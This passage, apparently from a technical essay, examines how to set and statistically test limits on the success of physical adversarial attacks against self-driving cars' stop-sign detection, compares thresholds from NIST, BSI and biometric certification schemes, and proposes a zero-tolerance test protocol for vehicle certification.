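The effect of a given rate of missed frames depends on the tracker's settings. If the detector misses 90% of frames independently, it misses all of a given run of 6 frames 53% of the time (0.9⁶), but all of a given run of 40 only 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). Such a run can start at many points during an approach, so over 60 frames, or 3 seconds, a run of 6 misses is almost certain and a run of 40 has a 4% chance. The same 90% miss rate would therefore nearly always erase an existing track if the tracker deletes tracks after 6 consecutive misses, but rarely if it deletes them after 40.

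An attack needs a much lower success rate to prevent a track from forming. If it causes independent misses in 50% of frames, a tracker that needs four detections in a row still forms a track in about 75% of 40-frame approaches. If the miss rate rises to 70%, the tracker forms one in about 20% of approaches.

Misses in neighbouring frames are correlated because the views look alike. In the extreme case, the detector misses every frame on 90% of drives and none on the rest. It then misses all 40 frames in a given run 90% of the time, compared with 1.5% if misses were independent, even though the average miss rate is 90% in both cases.

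### Different limits for hiding and appearing attacks

Sign memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, so the two need different limits. Trackers without long memory have a milder form of this imbalance. With the settings that Jia and colleagues used, a poster that fools the detector for 0.2 seconds creates a false object that lasts another 2 seconds. In the calculation for 40-frame approaches, an appearing attack that has an independent 50% chance of success in each frame creates a false track in 75% of approaches, while a hiding attack with the same rate prevents a real track in only 25%.

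For a hiding attack, the wrong action is crossing the stop line. For an appearing attack, it is braking for a sign that isn't there, or displaying that sign if the car only informs the driver. That test must use a harmless poster as its baseline and continue until the car has passed.

Appearing tests should also focus on posters that a person would not take for a sign. Anyone can put up a genuine stop sign where none belongs, and a car that obeys it has made no perception error. But if a poster that looks like street art stops cars, a driver or road crew may not recognise it as the cause.

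### How many drives a limit needs

One drive with 400 frames is one trial of whether the car stops. Even as a measure of the average per frame, it holds much less information than 400 separate observations. If ρ is the correlation between the results of frames from the same drive, n frames are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The infrared display's success rate ranged from 23% to 60% over five repeated drives, which suggests a ρ of very roughly 0.1. At that value, 400 frames are worth about ten.

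In stop sign tests with a simulated car, Wang and colleagues based each detection rate on at least 400 frames. If those frames were independent, a rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. But when the team later tested a different print of Zhao's stickers on the same detector, the result at 15 to 20 m was almost reversed. The margin of error doesn't account for variation between prints and test days.

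Success rates measured at only a few positions are uncertain too. ShapeShifter's "person" pattern produced its target label at 13 of 15 indoor positions, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 96% by the Wilson method. That interval may be too narrow, because it treats the positions as independent although they shared one print and one room.

For tests without any failures, the calculation is short. If the car fails on a share p of approaches, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

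p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The simulated car made ten runs for each setting and the production cars made three, both too few to show that a car resists a given pattern on 95% of approaches.

Repeated runs with the same print can also make a success rate look more certain than it is. The attacks on production cars succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, which gives an interval of 3% to 14% for the success rate if every run counts separately. But each combination of car, sign and pattern worked either in every run or in none, so the data are closer to 2 successes in 30 combinations, with an interval of 2% to 21%. More runs per combination would show how reliable each attack is, but testers need more patterns and cars to estimate how often a new pattern works on a new car.

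Time is the main obstacle to doing more runs. Wang and colleagues needed over 2 hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs, and estimated that 30 runs with each would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely. A laboratory can reduce the effect of changing light by alternating clean and attacked drives, so that the light changes equally for both, and by spreading the test over several days at the same hour.

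### Thresholds that others have proposed

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) come closest to proposing a pass mark for attacked road signs, in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST. They ran five detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h), in varied weather and with obstructions, graffiti and adversarial patches. The detectors pass if their average confidence that a stop sign is present reaches 0.75 before the car comes within 25.55 m of the sign and does not fall below 0.75 afterwards. A detector's confidence counts as zero if it is below 0.20.

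This rule is better than an average across frames because it counts only detections made while the car can still stop, and it catches cases where the software detects a sign and then loses it. The stopping distance depends on the road surface. With the formula in the study and a reaction time of 1 second, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet. An attack that delays detection until 35 m is therefore harmless on a dry road but not on a wet one. The dry figure assumes braking at about 7.2 m/s², harder than the 6 m/s² that Wang and colleagues used as the maximum.

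Averaging confidence over five detectors is harder to defend as a test of a car. If four detectors have a confidence of 0.95 and the fifth has 0, the average is 0.76 and the sign passes the 0.75 threshold, even though a car using the fifth detector would miss it. If all five have a confidence of 0.70, the sign fails, although each might well report it. Vassilev and colleagues chose 0.75 to favour agreement among the detectors and reduce false alarms, and they state that it is not a universal safety benchmark.

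*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the car supplier ZF, the testing company TÜVIT and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), proposes that performance must stay within an "allowed worst-case error". Its trial audit of a sign classifier required an accuracy above 90%. The classifier failed both tests, reaching about 79% in simulated heavy rain and 21% under a digital attack.

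They chose 90% only to demonstrate the procedure, and wrote that experts would have to justify the figure for a real system. They also considered physical attacks a larger threat than the digital one they used. If used as a model for a road test, the audit would have the same weakness as other per-image scores, because a figure of 90% of cropped images does not show which part of an approach the other 10% come from.

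Other safety work leaves the threshold to the developer. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) calls for an explicit definition of how much robustness is sufficient. In its example of a system that detects railway tracks, it also lets developers argue that attacks are not relevant, if a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application approves the argument. That argument would be hard to justify for road signs, because anyone can reach them.

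Biometrics has gone further, because laboratories routinely test whether masks and photographs fool face recognition. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, defines the attack success rate separately for each type of fake in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). According to the document's revision history, the limit in 2018 was 20% for most types, and no type was allowed to reach 50%. The limit became 7% in 2020, and the 2021 revision introduced two levels of certification with limits of 15% and 7%. The 2020 revision also set the limit for wrongly rejecting genuine users at 5%, compared with 3% in a 2017 draft. Requiring more evidence before a car's software accepts a sign involves a similar trade-off, because the software may also reject more real signs.

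The test laboratory iBeta sets a stricter limit, allowing 1% of attacks to succeed in its second-level test, according to its service guide, *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*. The laboratory makes 750 attempts with five types of fake and may spend up to $300 on materials for each type. New Zealand is also stricter, requiring 99% resistance at its two higher levels of identity assurance, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand sets thresholds for liveness detection in rules defining trusted assurance*.

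The iBeta test is a useful model because it specifies the number of attempts and the attacker's budget along with the limit. Its figures don't transfer to cars, because a phone can lock after a few failed attempts, whereas every car that passes an altered sign is a new attempt.

### Where the number could come from

One approach is to estimate how often errors would cause a crash. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for ordinary perception errors by multiplying the rate of the dangerous error (0.23) by how often the dangerous situation arises (0.0022 per frame, or once every 500 m) and by the chance of a crash, cautiously set to 1. The result is 0.00051 crashes per frame, which a safety expert compares with a limit chosen in advance. At the study's 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, that is one crash every 2.2 km, so the result can't support a decision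 without a realistic crash probability.

For attacks, the frequency is harder to estimate than the crash probability. Engineers can measure how often rain and fog occur, but an attacker decides how many signs to alter and where. If 1,000 cars with the same software pass one altered stop sign each day, an attack success rate of 1% causes ten missed stops a day until someone removes the stickers. At a quiet junction with ten such cars a day, the same rate causes one missed stop every ten days.

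If one stop sign in a million carries an attack, a car that misses every attacked sign still has an excellent record when risk is averaged over all driving. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on safety arguments for automated vehicles, separates global limits on risk from limits for particular scenarios. An attacked sign needs a scenario limit, which applies once the car encounters the sign, however rarely that happens.

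The limit can still depend on how much harm an attack could cause. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) puts crafted attacks in the worst class for controllability, because a self-driving car without a human fallback has no driver to correct the error. It recommends strong countermeasures but doesn't specify a maximum attack success rate. A car that only displays signs to an attentive driver could reasonably have a looser limit.

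The second possible source is the failure rate without an attack. A regulator could require that the attacked car do no worse than the clean one, or only slightly worse. This isolates the attack's effect, but a system that often fails without an attack could still pass unless the clean car also has to meet a standard, as it does in the requirement for the 50 km/h road. The comparison is also weak when the test has few runs. If a car fails in 3 of 10 attacked runs and 0 of 10 clean ones, chance alone would put all three failures in the attacked runs about 11% of the time.

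The third option is to fail the car for any successful attack that the laboratory can reproduce. This rule needs no estimate of how many signs attackers will alter, and it suits the threat because an attacker needs only one pattern that works.

### Zero tolerance

The argument for allowing no successes is that an attacker can test many patterns on a rented car in private, then repeatedly use only the best one. If each new pattern had a 2% chance of working reliably, 100 attempts would produce at least one such pattern 87% of the time. A car with a reliable weakness would then pass a limit on the average success rate over all patterns, as production car C2 would have with an 80% pass mark.

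The BSI comes closest to this position. It writes that AI systems in automated driving must show "maximum resilience" against attacks, but gives no number. The biometric schemes, by contrast, allow a small, stated attack success rate.

Testing cannot prove that the failure rate is zero, however. Even 299 runs without a failure leave a rate of 1% plausible, and they cover only the patterns the laboratory tried. A single failure may also have an ordinary cause, such as glare, that would have affected an unaltered sign too. With a limit of zero, the verdict would partly depend on how long the laboratory kept testing.

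Defenders of a non-zero limit can also point out that other safeguards may catch the error. A map may contain the stop sign, emergency braking may prevent the collision, and a driver may be watching. This argument works against limits on missed frames, but much less well against a limit on wrong actions. If the car crosses the line in a full vehicle test, its map, tracker and memory have already failed to prevent the error. Emergency braking might still prevent a crash with a vehicle ahead, but it does not make the car obey the sign. The only further safeguard is a driver who takes no part in the test, and fully automated cars have no driver.

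A workable compromise is zero tolerance for repeatable failures. For the hiding test on the 50 km/h road, the following rules would complete the requirement. Like the rest of it, they are a new proposal:

1. A failure is an attacked approach in which the car does not stop before the line.
2. The laboratory drives each of the 17 combinations of speed and layout twice with each of the two patterns, for a total of 68 attacked approaches.
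3. After a failure, it repeats that approach up to ten times with the same print. A second failure means that the car fails the test.
4. If the car passes, the laboratory picks the combination and pattern that left the least room to stop, and drives 59 new approaches with them. The car must stop in all 59.
5. The report gives the number of runs and failures for every combination, along with the clean results and the attacker's budget and knowledge of the software.

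If an attack works on 20% of approaches, the ten repeats would confirm it 89% of the time. The 59 further runs have to be new, because reusing the drives that identified the worst case would bias the result. At about 3 minutes per drive, the pace of the production-car tests, the 127 approaches would take a little over 6 hours. Driving 59 approaches for each of the 34 combinations of conditions and pattern would take about 100 hours.

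The last stage often rejects good systems. A car that fails on 1% of attacked approaches has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs. If the laboratory instead drives 93 approaches and allows one failure, passing still shows a failure rate below 5%, and the chance of rejecting that car drops to 24%. This requires 34 more drives and allows a car to pass after running a stop sign once.
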